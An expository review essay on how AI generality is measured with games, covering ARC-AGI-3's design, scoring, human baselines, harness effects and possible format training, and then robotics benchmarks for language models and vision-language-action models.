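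The finding holds up better in games that keep running while the model thinks. Luo and colleagues' RealtimeBench gives models the game state as text. GPT-6.1 Sol, which took about 19 seconds per response, beat a faster model in five of six game types when the games paused. When the games kept running, it averaged 1.51 out of 100 and the faster model averaged 13.51. In another comparison, removing the pauses lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's score by 34.5 points to 17.6, while a much smaller model trained on gameplay dropped only 4.4 points to 29.5.

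Training on gameplay has also narrowed the gap with beginners. *Game2Player* trained a small model on 307 hours of play in web games, which raised its progress on GameWorld from 30.0% to 53.1%. That is higher than any model scored in the original GameWorld study but still below the novice's score.

Togelius and his colleagues also claim that language models lack a way to accumulate and refine knowledge over long play. The evidence is mixed. In S3Gym, a test that Luo and colleagues describe, models explore seven games and then play new configurations of them. Written summaries of past attempts helped when the lessons formed a general strategy, but keeping more of the original record could work better in games that required precise responses to particular situations. The models received descriptions of the games, so they didn't have to discover everything.

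Lumine 2's progress in Phantom Blade Zero is closer to what the top-100 challenge requires, but the published results include no comparison with a beginner.

### What each side knows before the game starts

*Leveling the Playing Field* (2019) distinguishes several ways a contest between people and machines can be unfair, including differences in what each side perceives, how it acts, how long it has trained and what else it knows. Perception and action are relatively easy to equalise, at least when both sides use the same screen and keys, but prior knowledge is much harder.

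The participants in *AI GameStore* were 39 years old on average, so they had been awake for more than 200,000 hours of their lives. If we count those hours, the Frostbite result looks less one-sided. DQN had to learn to see during its 924 hours, while children take 18 to 24 months to recognise individual objects quickly and accurately. But people can use what they learned in childhood in every later game, whereas DQN had to repeat its 924 hours of training for each one.

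Pretraining resembles childhood in that it happens once and its results can be used in many games. A language model has read far more than any person could, but has much less experience of acting on what it sees, so counting hours or words doesn't fairly measure the prior experience of either. Chollet's definition rightly counts only knowledge relevant to the task, but nobody can measure that knowledge precisely for a person or a large model.

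Knowledge inherited through evolution makes people's prior experience even harder to measure. Infants as young as two months expect objects to move as connected wholes, and it isn't clear how many hours of experience that knowledge is worth. Dubey and colleagues suggest that the knowledge people acquire earliest matters most in games, but their data fit this only roughly. Players took almost the same time to finish when objects were hidden among decoys as when similar things were made to look different, although they died more often with decoys. The effects of removing the meaning of objects and of disguising which surfaces could support the player were too similar to rank.

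People also have an advantage because designers make games for them. *Assessing Adaptive World Models in Machines with Novel Games* (2025) argues that new test games should keep this advantage by being intuitive for average players, because the aim is to measure human-like adaptation. *AI GameStore* likewise weights games by how likely people are to create and share them, whereas Legg and Hutter's measure gives more weight to simpler environments. Favoring human games is sensible when testing an AI that will work among people. But Dubey's participants struggled once a game no longer suited human expectations, so tests built on human games measure generality only within the range of games that suit people.

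Researchers could study a language model's prior knowledge without quantifying it, by giving the model the same series of altered games that Dubey and colleagues gave people. If the model slowed down much more than people when the pictures lost their meaning, it would be relying more on recognising familiar things. If it slowed down less, its success in ordinary games would be better evidence of an ability to learn.

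### Actions, time, computation and money

Even the number of actions depends on how researchers count them. The people who played Dubey's small game made 3,000 inputs in under a minute, or more than 50 a second. Nobody presses keys that fast, so the software evidently kept counting inputs while a key was held down. Popular Science converts the agent's 4 million inputs into about 37 hours of play, which assumes about 30 inputs a second. At the human players' rate, they would take about 22 hours. The article compares the 37 hours with the ten hours or less that people usually need to learn a new game's mechanics, which understates the gap because people finished this game in about a minute.

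Counting actions is most useful when each action carries a risk, as when a robot might break something. But it leaves out thinking time, so a model that considers each move for a minute gets the same score as one that responds at once. Real time includes the thinking. The models in *AI GameStore* often took at least 20 minutes to play what people played in two, so they were slower as well as worse. GPT-6.1 Sol usually beat the faster model in games that paused while the models thought, but lost to it on average in games that kept running, so the choice of measure decides which model does better. Real time is the right measure for a driver or a teammate, but it also depends on hardware, so a faster chip would improve a model's score even if the model had learned nothing more.

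Counting operations would separate the model's efficiency from the chip's, but there is no agreed way to count them in a brain. Energy is easier to compare. A brain uses about 20 watts, while a single consumer graphics card can use several hundred. Researchers would still have to decide whether to include the energy used in pretraining, and how to allocate it. Each game's share would be tiny if they divided it among everyone who uses the model, but any large model would look inefficient if they assigned it all to one game.

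The dollar price of a run combines all these costs in one figure. GPT-6 Astra's run through Portal cost $571. At $20 an hour, that would pay a person for more than 28 hours, and most people finish Portal in a few hours. A company choosing between a person and a model needs this comparison, but it is a poor measure of intelligence because a model's price can fall by half overnight without any change in what the model can learn.

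## ARC-AGI-3, a test built from hidden games

Researchers can reduce the problems of contamination and genre conventions by designing their own games and keeping them secret. In the General Game Playing competitions, programs received the written rules of each new game shortly before play. In 2014 the General Video Game AI competition (GVGAI) began testing programs on unseen arcade-style games. Its main track withheld the written rules but supplied a simulator, so a program could test moves before making them. Programs in both competitions could look ahead from the start, and many of the best relied on tree search. The competitions therefore tested how well programs could plan in a new game more than how well they could learn how it works.

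ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3 on 25 March 2026 to test both abilities. Designers made its 135 games by hand. According to ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the games come with no instructions, rules or stated goals.

### Games without instructions

At each turn, the agent receives a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and chooses one action. According to the foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a game offers some or all of seven actions: five keys, an undo key and a click on any cell. Nothing changes until the agent acts. In some games the agent moves a character, and in others it only operates mechanisms. The agent therefore has a minimal body, and a good score is little evidence that it has the perception and control SIMA 2 needs.

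The designers assumed only the basic knowledge that Chollet recommends for comparisons with people. They left out letters, numbers, recognisable pictures such as keys, and conventions such as green for "go". They refer to each game by a four-character code such as ls20 and keep its name secret, because the name could give away a rule. Every game has at least six levels and several rules. The first level is an easy introduction, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

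To rule out lucky wins, the team tested the games with random actions for up to a million steps. The team aimed for levels that random play solves at most once in 10,000 attempts, but allowed easier introductory levels, such as the first level of the game ls20, which random play wins once in 355 attempts.

The designers also wanted each game to differ from the others. They tested whether one program could solve two of the games while being at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. This test detects only near-duplicates. If two 100-line solutions share 80 lines, a joint program needs 120 lines, which is only 40% shorter than 200, so the games count as distinct.

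ARC Prize published 25 games as a demonstration and kept 110 hidden. It uses 55 of the hidden games, the semi-private set, to test companies' models over the internet. The companies' servers receive every frame, so there is a small risk that these games leak. The other 55, the fully private set, are for a competition. The hidden games are harder than the public ones and mostly have different rules.

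This split is a response to contamination in ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, which used static puzzles. The official puzzles were private but closely resembled the public ones. A company could have a model generate millions of similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the reasoning that worked. A model trained this way has little left to work out in the test, even if it has never seen the test puzzles. The foundation believes this happened, intentionally or not. Its evidence comes from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, which received puzzles as grids of numbers with no mention of ARC or colours. In its reasoning, the model referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, matching ARC's colour code. It had evidently learned the format, though this doesn't show that it had practised on millions of puzzles.

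### What a human score of 100% means

ARC Prize tested the games on members of the public in San Francisco. Each person came for 90 minutes, received a fee plus $5 for every game they completed, and had one attempt at each game. They got the same short prompt as the models and were not told the rules. *ARC-AGI-3* reports 486 participants across 414 candidate games, while ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports 458 participants. About ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of them completed every level.

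The launch announcement's claim that humans score 100% therefore holds for the set of games but not for a typical person. In ARC Prize's data for the 25 public games, people finished the game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten players finished the game r11l, but only two of 14 finished bp35. The hidden games are even harder. Alberto writes in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that humans reliably score above 90%, but these data don't support that.

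People would probably have done better if they had kept trying longer. The time limit was 20 to 30 minutes per game, but half of the unsuccessful attempts lasted less than six minutes. People earned the same $5 for each game they completed, so it made sense to leave a hard game and try another.

### The scoring formula

ARC Prize scores each completed level by comparing the agent's number of actions with a human baseline:

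level score = (human actions ÷ agent's actions)²

If the baseline is 10 actions, an agent that takes 20 scores (10 ÷ 20)² = 25%, and one that takes 100 scores (10 ÷ 100)² = 1%. Squaring the ratio penalises agents that try everything until something works. Only actions in the game count, not the thinking between them. A level the agent doesn't complete scores zero.

Later levels count for more. In a game with six levels, the first has a weight of 1, the second a weight of 2 and so on, for a total of 21. Suppose an agent completes the first three levels but takes twice as many actions as a human on each, which earns 25% per level, and then gets stuck. Its score for the game is 25% × (1 + 2 + 3) ÷ 21, or about 7%, even though it completed half the levels. The final score is the average of the scores for all games.

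To save money, ARC Prize stops an agent that has used five times the baseline on a level. The foundation considers the effect negligible because the agent would score at most 4% on that level anyway. But the agent also can't attempt the later levels, which have larger weights. An agent that learns a rule slowly on level 2 therefore scores almost nothing, even if it would have used the rule well on later levels.

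The original baseline was the second-best of ten first-time players, with a maximum score of 100% per level, as The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* correctly reports. In April 2026, ARC Prize changed the baseline to the median player on each level and raised the maximum to 115%. It had found a level where one unlucky early choice made it impossible to match the best players. It had also found that people who beat the baseline on every level but one still scored below 100%. Scores published at launch use the second-best player, and those from later in the year, including GPT-6 Astra's, use the median. The change raised scores by only about half a percentage point.

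The median includes only the people who completed the level. For the last level of bp35, that was just two people.

The forum writer momom2 calls the contrast between 100% for people and under 1% for AI basically p-hacking, which means adjusting an analysis until it gives the desired result. ARC Prize kept only games that some people could finish, took its baseline from those who succeeded and squared any shortfall. This is a fair criticism of the 100%, which follows from how ARC Prize chose the games and the baseline. But squaring doesn't explain the low AI scores. Agents have to stop at five times the baseline number of actions, so a score of 0.5% would be at most 2.5% without squaring. The writer also objects that the score can't show superhuman play. This is fair too, because an agent that needs half as many actions as people gets almost the same score as one that only matches them.

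### From below 1% to 100% in eight months

ARC Prize now reports results from two harnesses. The standard harness is the same for every model. It sends the model the current frame and any notes the model wrote earlier in the game, but the model's private reasoning is discarded after each action. The paper describes this minimal setup as using no harness. The provider adapter uses features that the model's developer built for long conversations. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, it preserves the model's reasoning from one request to the next and compacts long conversations by replacing older parts with a shorter version. ARC Prize does not describe any memory across separate attempts at a game.

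The table gives scores on the semi-private set.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Grok-4.20 | 0.1% to 0.5% | – |
| Spring | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | – |
| Before July | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | – |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
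| 4 December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| 4 December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | probably 97.7% |
| 4 December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The December scores for each harness come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. ARC Prize's *Results* confirms 100% for GPT-6.2 and 97.5% for Gemini 4 Argon but doesn't name the harness. It also lists 97.7% for Fable 5.2, which must come from a different harness than its 81.2% score, most likely the provider adapter. If so, the best model depends on the harness, since Fable 5.2 leads with the standard harness and GPT-6.2 Astra with the adapter.

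Skill at static puzzles does not guarantee success in the games. ARC Prize lists Inkling 2 Small, a model that Thinking Machines released in November, at 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 but only 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. A static puzzle includes the examples that reveal the rule, but in a game the agent has to produce its own examples by choosing what to try, then remember the results.

Competition entries, which had to run without the internet, also improved. Tufa Labs won a preview in the summer of 2025 with 12.58% on three hidden games, then won the full competition in December 2026 with 72.56%. The $700,000 grand prize for a score of 100% is still unclaimed. Entrants build these systems specifically for ARC-AGI-3, so the results show how much preparing for the format can raise scores, even without the largest models.

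### How models failed in the spring

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 replays of the two models in the public games. The analysts wrote a winning strategy for each game, had coding agents compare it with the model's reasoning, and checked the findings by hand. Both models had scored below 0.5% on the semi-private set, but some replays include a completed level. GPT-5.5's reasoning wasn't visible in the official test, so the analysts used a separate mode that prompted it to explain its choices. These explanations may differ from the reasoning behind its official score.

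Most often, a model noticed what an action did but not what it was for. In cd82, the player has to turn a container and dip it in paint to reproduce a target picture. By its sixth action, Opus 4.7 had seen that one key turned the container and another dipped it, but it never combined the two into a plan.

The models also mistook unfamiliar games for familiar ones. GPT-5.5 treated ls20 as Breakout, and Tetris, Frogger and Pong come up in other replays. The model would guess how the whole game worked from a resemblance in one part of the screen, then waste actions testing the guess. Prior knowledge also misled Gemini in Pokémon Blue.

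Passing a level sometimes reinforced a wrong theory of the game. Opus 4.7 acted on the theory that a click teleported its character in ka59, and the first level was easy enough that it still finished in 37 actions. The second level required pushing objects and matching shapes, but Opus kept clicking the targets and never recovered. It scored 2.04% for the game, since the first of the seven levels has only 1/28 of the weight. The shortcut in Pong was similar, because the reward there also reinforced a rule that happened to work.

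Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 had similar scores but played differently. Opus 4.7 settled on a theory quickly and acted on it even when the theory was wrong. GPT-5.5 considered more ideas, sometimes including the right one, but did not commit to any. In the game ar25, it described the mirrored movement correctly, then returned to the possibility that the game was Tetris.

### How GPT-6 Astra played

A few months later, GPT-6 Astra with the provider adapter used fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI systems could finish the games. Instead, once a leading model has worked out a game's rules, it generally carries out a solution about as efficiently as a person.

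Astra's notes suggest that it understood the rules. With the standard harness, it invented a compact notation to record objects, positions and plans. In one game it wrote "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", an ordered list of changes to two mechanisms that it identified by colour. In another it recorded the turn number, its position, and that it was facing west and carrying nothing. Astra went from observing separate effects to planning with them, which Opus 4.7 failed to do in cd82. However, ARC Prize gives selected examples and doesn't report how often the notes were correct.

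In a third harness, PRO-LONG, Astra could also write and run code. For tu93, a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes. It later added programs to handle combat and moving patrols, and one that checked its predictions against what happened. The people tested had no such tools, so ARC Prize attributes these results to the model and its tools together.

Other evidence suggests that finding the rules is a large part of the difficulty. In *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents*, Lehmann (2026) made 20 unpublished games in the style of ARC-AGI-3 and gave language models the source code. After some feedback on other levels, the four strongest models, including GPT-6 Astra, wrote Python programs that succeeded in 97% to 100% of attempts at levels the models had not seen. Such programs had success rates of 43% to 75% on the harder public ARC-AGI-3 games, so planning can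 still be difficult when the rules are known.

The comparison with people favours the model in two ways. The participants earned money for finishing games, not for using fewer actions, so they had little reason to think for a minute before a move that took a second to try. The score also ignores the cost of Astra's thinking. Astra learned from less interaction than people did, but its best run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games, while a person cost about $13 per attempt before bonuses.

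### When only the harness changes

Astra's widely quoted scores of 62.7% and 99.9% are its best results on each of two harnesses, from runs that used different amounts of reasoning. ARC Prize also reports results with the same reasoning setting on both harnesses.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
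| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The amount of reasoning made a large difference with the standard harness but almost none with the adapter. With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even at the "none" setting, where it should have had little or no hidden reasoning to preserve. This suggests that much of the benefit came from keeping a fuller record of the game. The adapter also made runs about 3.7 times as fast and used 49% fewer tokens in cases that both harnesses solved, presumably because the model didn't have to work out the same things again after every move.

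The title of Constantin (2026), *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, draws a strong conclusion from this gap. But an earlier dispute shows that a better harness is not enough by itself. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8% on the semi-private set in July. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI argued that the official harness had held the model back by discarding its reasoning, and reran it with retained reasoning and compaction. Sol then completed all six levels of the game cd82, where no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

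The two settings roughly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games, as OpenAI's title says, from 13.3% with the official harness to 38.3%. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares this with the 30.2% that Claude Opus 5 scored in the official test, but the comparison is unfair to Opus 5 because the public games are easier. OpenAI's result therefore doesn't show that Sol is better than Opus 5. With similar features, Astra scored 99.9% on the harder hidden games, so most of the difference between the two OpenAI models comes from the models themselves.

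Chollet accepted part of OpenAI's case. In the reply that The Decoder quotes, he rules out harnesses that are designed for the test or contain knowledge of its format, but allows general settings that any customer can use. He acknowledges that using different settings for different companies makes comparisons less equal, but accepts this if the settings and costs are public. Since September, ARC Prize has published both kinds of score.

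ARC Prize excludes custom harnesses because their designers may have done some of the thinking for the model. Before the launch, it hired researchers to build harnesses for three public games and tried them on the rest of the public set. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a variant of tr87 and 0.0% on bp35. Without it, the model scored 0.0% on both. The Decoder describes tr87 as a known game and bp35 as an unfamiliar one, and the paper concludes that such harnesses don't carry over to unseen games.

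But tr87 was not one of the three games the researchers had worked with (ls20, ft09 and vc33). According to the paper, they couldn't see the full public set at the time. If so, both games were new to the harness, which transferred very well to one and not at all to the other. The result is good evidence that a harness can be unreliable, but not that it helps only on games its designers knew. It also shows that Opus 4.6 could handle the grid format well enough to win with the right support.

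Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) went further in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* with a harness called Schema. Like Twin, it has the model write the game's rules as a program, test it and plan with it. Claude Opus 4.8 had scored 1.5% on the hidden games with the standard harness. With Schema and some help from the stronger Claude Fable 5, it reached 98.98% on the public ones. This score somewhat overstates the system's ability, because Zeng and colleagues used Fable 5 to rerun every game that scored below 80 and kept the better result. Schema's designers also had access to the public games. Even so, the models already had the skills to write and test a theory of a game, and the harness got them to use those skills consistently.

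The standard harness is better for comparing different companies' models, since every model works under the same conditions. The provider adapter is fairer for comparing models with people, because people don't forget their reasoning after every move. ARC Prize still believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness by deciding for itself what to write down, but no model had done so by December.

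### Practice with the format

Astra and Opus 5 came out months after the public games became available to play. Their developers could have made thousands of similar games and trained the models on them, much as ARC Prize suspects happened with the earlier puzzles. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* raises this possibility for Opus 5 and notes that Anthropic has not explained the model's improvement.

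Guanghan Ning tested models on Witness, his private set of puzzle games. Opus 5 had scored about 20 times as high as Opus 4.8 on ARC-AGI-3, but on Witness its improvement was far smaller, and it only tied with Fable 5 and Kimi K3. In one game with common mechanics, it stated the hidden rules before making its first move, so it must have guessed them from experience of similar games. In another game, which combined rules in a less familiar way, it scored below Opus 4.8. Ning considers this pattern consistent with training on the genre, though his test can't show what data Anthropic used.

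Practice of this kind could also explain part of Astra's efficiency. An agent that knows the kinds of rules designers tend to use needs fewer experiments to learn which ones apply. The lenient check for similarity between games makes this more likely, since two hidden games could have a lot in common and still pass it. People also got some practice, as each participant tried about nine games in a session, but a developer could give a model far more.

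Practice is probably only part of the explanation. The hidden games mostly use different rules from the public ones, so a model that knew only the format would still have to discover which rules applied in each game. The competition gives a rough idea of what preparation can achieve without the largest models: teams with months to design systems for the format, and a strong incentive to do so, reached 72.56%. Astra's notes also record rules and positions from the game it was playing. Most plausibly, the leading models do learn new rules during play, but learn faster when the rules resemble ones they saw in training.

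By Chollet's definition, such preparation counts as prior knowledge and makes the achievement less impressive. We don't know how much preparation there was, because companies don't disclose what they train on. A good test would run the same models on hidden games by designers outside ARC Prize, with a different kind of screen and different controls. If Astra again needed fewer actions than people, practice with the ARC-AGI-3 format could not be the reason.

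### Why ARC Prize does not call it AGI

When ARC Prize launched the test, it said that a perfect score would not prove AGI, and it maintained this after Astra's result. It calls the result a major milestone and meaningful progress towards generalisation, but its definition of AGI covers every skill a human can acquire, and a set of small grid games tests few of them. It also notes that the games are deterministic, with fixed rules and a definite goal, while the real world is more complex and open-ended.

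The games are deterministic, which makes learning much easier. If pressing a key rotates an object, it will do so again under the same conditions, so one careful experiment can show what an action does. In a world with chance events, an agent has to repeat an action to tell a rule from a coincidence. The games also pause while the agent thinks, which helps slow models, and some games let it undo a mistake.

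A defined goal also makes the task easier. The agent isn't told the goal of an ARC-AGI-3 game, but it can assume that there is one and that the game will show when the goal has been reached. Someone improving a company's software or tidying a house must decide what counts as an improvement and when to stop.

The result still matters despite these limits, because models now succeed in dozens of hidden games. In the spring, ARC Prize argued that agents would fail with unfamiliar websites and office tools in much the same ways as they failed in its games. If that is right, the improvement since then should also help agents with those tasks, but only tests on them can confirm it.

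ARC Prize is now working on ARC-AGI-4, which it aims to release in the first quarter of 2027. Faisal reports that the test will target the "invention gap" with tasks that require new ideas rather than known ones. The change fits ARC Prize's consistent description of its tests as a series that changes as AI improves, though critics could call it moving the goalposts. The new aim makes the human comparison harder. ARC Prize showed that people can solve its games by having about ten members of the public try each one for a few minutes, but few people could invent something new under those conditions.

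## From game worlds to robots

An agent can usually recover from a mistake in a game, but a robot that drops a plate can't undo the damage. Tests with robots show whether skills learned in games, or from text and images, still work in the physical world, which nobody designed to be playable. Operating in the physical world is a stated aim of SIMA 2, and other groups have begun to measure how much of these skills transfers.

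### What a physical body adds

In most games, the player presses a key and the software attaches a cup to the character's hand. A robot has to approach the cup from a workable angle and grip it with suitable force. If it gets either wrong, the cup may slip, as the Vietnamese news site Kiến Thức notes in *AI vẫn bất lực khi điều khiển robot làm trọn vẹn* (2026). Robots also have to handle different surfaces. A Fauna Robotics robot could walk on almost any floor but tripped on an unusually rough carpet, according to Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs*.

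Cameras also pick up glare and reflections. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) describes language models steering a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot. While looking for a table, Grok 4.1 Fast saw the table's reflection in a glass door and sent the robot charging at the door until the researchers stopped it. In another run, Claude Opus 4.6 judged that a small bin was out of the way, but the robot walked into it, caught a leg and dragged it for a couple of metres.

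The physical world also doesn't pause while a model computes its next action. Berman and colleagues estimate that balancing a legged robot takes about 83 commands a second, while a language model produces 0.2 to 0.4 when it answers without reasoning first. Robot developers therefore use much smaller networks called vision-language-action (VLA) models, which turn an instruction and camera images into movements. One of them, π0, takes 73 milliseconds to produce a second of movement, according to Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*.

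After each attempt by a real robot, a person usually has to reset the scene, so researchers run few trials. The startup Pantograph needed a day and a half for 160 trials, even with six robots. NVIDIA's *How to Evaluate General-Purpose Robot Policies for Real-World Deployment* calculates that if a robot succeeds in 90% of 70 attempts, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from 80.5% to 95.9%. Simulated robots can make thousands of attempts, and researchers can pause and reset them, but success in simulation may not carry over to a real machine.

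### Game recordings as training for robots

Recordings of robots at work are scarce for the same reasons, and *D2E* proposes using recordings of games to make up for the shortage. In one month, 14 people recorded 335 hours of play in 31 games and other applications. By comparison, 50 people at 13 institutions took a year to collect DROID, a set of robot recordings of similar size. As with VPT, a network then inferred the key presses in a further 1,055 hours of online footage.

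The researchers pretrained a model with about a billion parameters on this gameplay, then fine-tuned it on robot tasks. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same model without pretraining it on the gameplay. The table gives success rates.

| Test | No gameplay | 259 hours recorded by people | About 1,300 hours, mostly labelled by the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO, simulated arm, all tasks | 84.8% | 96.6% | 92.2% |
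| LIBERO, long tasks only | 54.2% | 93.6% | 87.2% |
| Meta-World, simulated arm | 19.9% | 25.0% | 24.8% |
| CANVAS, simulated navigation | 75.3% | 75.3% | 83.3% |
| Real arm, putting a cube in a box | 70% | 80% | 80% |

*D2E* presents these results as transfer to real-world physical tasks, but only the last row involves a real robot. In 30 attempts each, the model trained on gameplay succeeded 24 times and the model without it 21 times, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The models had trained on 208 demonstrations of the same task, so the test doesn't show whether they could handle unfamiliar objects.

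The simulated results are stronger. Gameplay seems to have helped the model more with stringing actions together than with single movements. Most of the gain on LIBERO came from the long tasks, although the model already succeeded at over 93% of the others and had little room to improve. Meta-World's easiest tasks left plenty of room, yet success on them fell slightly after the 259 hours, from 55.4% to 53.6%. On the hardest tasks, it rose from 8% to 20%.

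Adding the online footage improved navigation but lowered scores on both simulated arms. The researchers suggest that manipulation depends more on precise human recordings than on the amount of data. Games may also teach navigation better than manipulation because players constantly steer a character around obstacles, but few games make them close individual fingers around an object.

Vincent Mitchell of General Intuition, a company that trains models on gameplay, told a conference in Helsinki in November 2026 that a shortage of training data is the main thing slowing robots down, the Finnish magazine ETN reports. The company has access to Medal, a platform where players upload billions of recordings a year. But the results ETN describes come from a game. MIRA, a world model trained on 10,000 hours of Rocket League, simulates a four-player match at 20 frames a second. ETN gives no success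 rate for a robot, so the case for robots is still only the company's claim, and *D2E* is better evidence. Mitchell accepts that models must eventually learn under real physical conditions.

### Nine language models and a humanoid

General-purpose language models offer another way to move from game worlds to robots. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested nine of them on a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. Each model wrote and ran code to direct the robot. A separate controller kept it balanced, as Laurente-Ticong explains in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*.

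The ten tasks ranged from playing a melody on a toy piano to loading a washing machine. For each task, a model had five practice episodes and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then faced ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts, and changes to the task itself, such as a different melody. An episode scored 100 for success, with partial credit for progress.

| Model | Average score |
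|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 71.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 57.5 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 53.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 48.2 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 46.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 46.1 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 45.5 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 29.1 |

In the navigation task, every model got the robot to its goal in every episode without moving a package. In the dishwasher task, only five dishes ended up in the rack in 90 episodes. No model finished an episode with any laundry in the washing machine.

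Grasping was a persistent problem. Whenever a model moved a box to a shelf successfully, the robot had pressed the box between its palms instead of closing its fingers around it, which would not work for a plate or a sock. In a separate experiment, Artificial Analysis told the models that a dish was fragile, and seven of the nine still broke it at least once.

The perfect navigation results are little evidence of walking skill, because the balance controller handled the walking. The older models that Berman and colleagues tested had to control the same kind of humanoid without a ready-made controller, and none ever got it to stand up from the floor. But the scores don't divide neatly into strong reasoning and weak manipulation, because GPT-6.2 Astra was also perfect on the piano, the abacus and the conveyor task, in which the robot fits a part onto a cart. Those three tasks and navigation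 account for 40 of its 61 successes. It succeeded in 21 of the 60 episodes of the other six tasks.

The new scenes are mildly novel, since the model is tested on tasks it has already practised, such as loading a dishwasher. The design still comes close to measuring intelligence as Chollet defines it, because it fixes the amount of practice and then measures skill.

Robots' Last Exam, a test released three days later, shows how much the body matters. It consists of 16 complete jobs in simulated cafés, shops and offices, such as making a drink. Claude Fable 5.2 completed five jobs with free-floating grippers and a movable camera, Claude Opus 5.5 two and GPT-6.2 Astra one. None of the nine models tested completed any job with a simulated two-armed robot that had normal limits on its movement, according to Kiến Thức.

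### Robot models in unfamiliar homes

Vision-language-action (VLA) models have the motor practice that language models lack, so we might expect them to do better with unfamiliar objects. The startup Physical Intelligence reports, with uninterrupted video, that its model π\*0.6 folded 50 different items of laundry it had never seen, in a home that was also new to it. The model had first trained with a method called Recap, because imitation alone had not made such models reliable. A robot trained only to imitate demonstrations makes small mistakes, and each one can leave it in a position that no demonstration covered.

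This is impressive, but 50 is the number of items folded, not a success rate. The result also comes from one home, where the laundry and room were new but the task of folding was not. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) extends generality in another way, with a VLA model that can control robots with different bodies. A second model breaks long tasks into steps for it.

Robot models do worse in independent tests. RoboChallenge tests models on real robots in 30 everyday tasks, such as placing objects and using tools. In January 2026 the leading model, Spirit v1.5, succeeded 50.33% of the time, and no other model had passed 50%, according to Xinhua's *Chinese AI startup tops global embodied intelligence benchmark* (2026). The models it beat included Physical Intelligence's earlier model π0.5. Understanding Robots finds almost no independent testing of the leading American robot models, so the public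 evidence for most of them is company videos and blog posts.

A high score can also depend on the tasks being familiar, as it did for the game champions. MolmoAct, a VLA model from the Allen Institute for AI, scored 86% on LIBERO but couldn't complete any of the three new tasks that Berman and colleagues made from LIBERO's own scenes. Tom's Hardware reports in *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time* that MolmoAct's successor, MolmoAct2, completed 0 of 100 trials on StationeryBench, a physical test. NVIDIA warns that when developers fine-tune and test a model in the same simulator, a good result may show only that the model memorised the setup.

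In *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, Béchard interviews a roboticist who calls Physical Intelligence's results incredibly impressive but says that the system might fail if the table, lighting and sock were different. In his experience, each step towards generality takes about ten times as much data.

Language models tend to have the opposite weakness. In RoboDojo, a simulated test with 42 tasks, one task is to arrange number tiles into the largest possible number, and another is to insert tubes into a rack. Understanding Robots reports that GPT-6 Astra did very well on tasks like the tile one and struggled with those that needed precision, while the best VLA models did the reverse. Astra briefly led the overall ranking, but another model might have come first if the test had included a few more precision tasks.

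Combining the two kinds of model sometimes helps. When Berman and colleagues let language models supervise MolmoAct, Claude Mythos Preview solved a significant portion of the three new tasks that MolmoAct couldn't do alone. But on the standard tasks, every language model made MolmoAct's results worse by overriding good suggestions.

### How much the controls explain

These results may mean that language models lack some part of general intelligence, and that this lack shows when they handle objects. Or the models may be intelligent enough but have had almost no motor practice and must work through poor controls.

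Robocurve, an independent robot tester, directly compared two sets of controls by having OpenAI's Astra stand three bottles upright with physical robot arms. With the original controls, the model had to wait for another response before each command. The modified controls let it adjust the speed of movement and send several commands at once. Laurente-Ticong reports the results.

| | Original controls | Modified controls |
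|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 5 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Median completion time | 16.6 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Average processing cost per attempt | $164.34 | $12.72 |

With ten attempts per condition, the true success rates are very uncertain, but a difference this large would arise only about 3% of the time if the controls had no effect. The model was allowed the same number of calls in both conditions, so with the original controls it may also have used up its calls on small movements.

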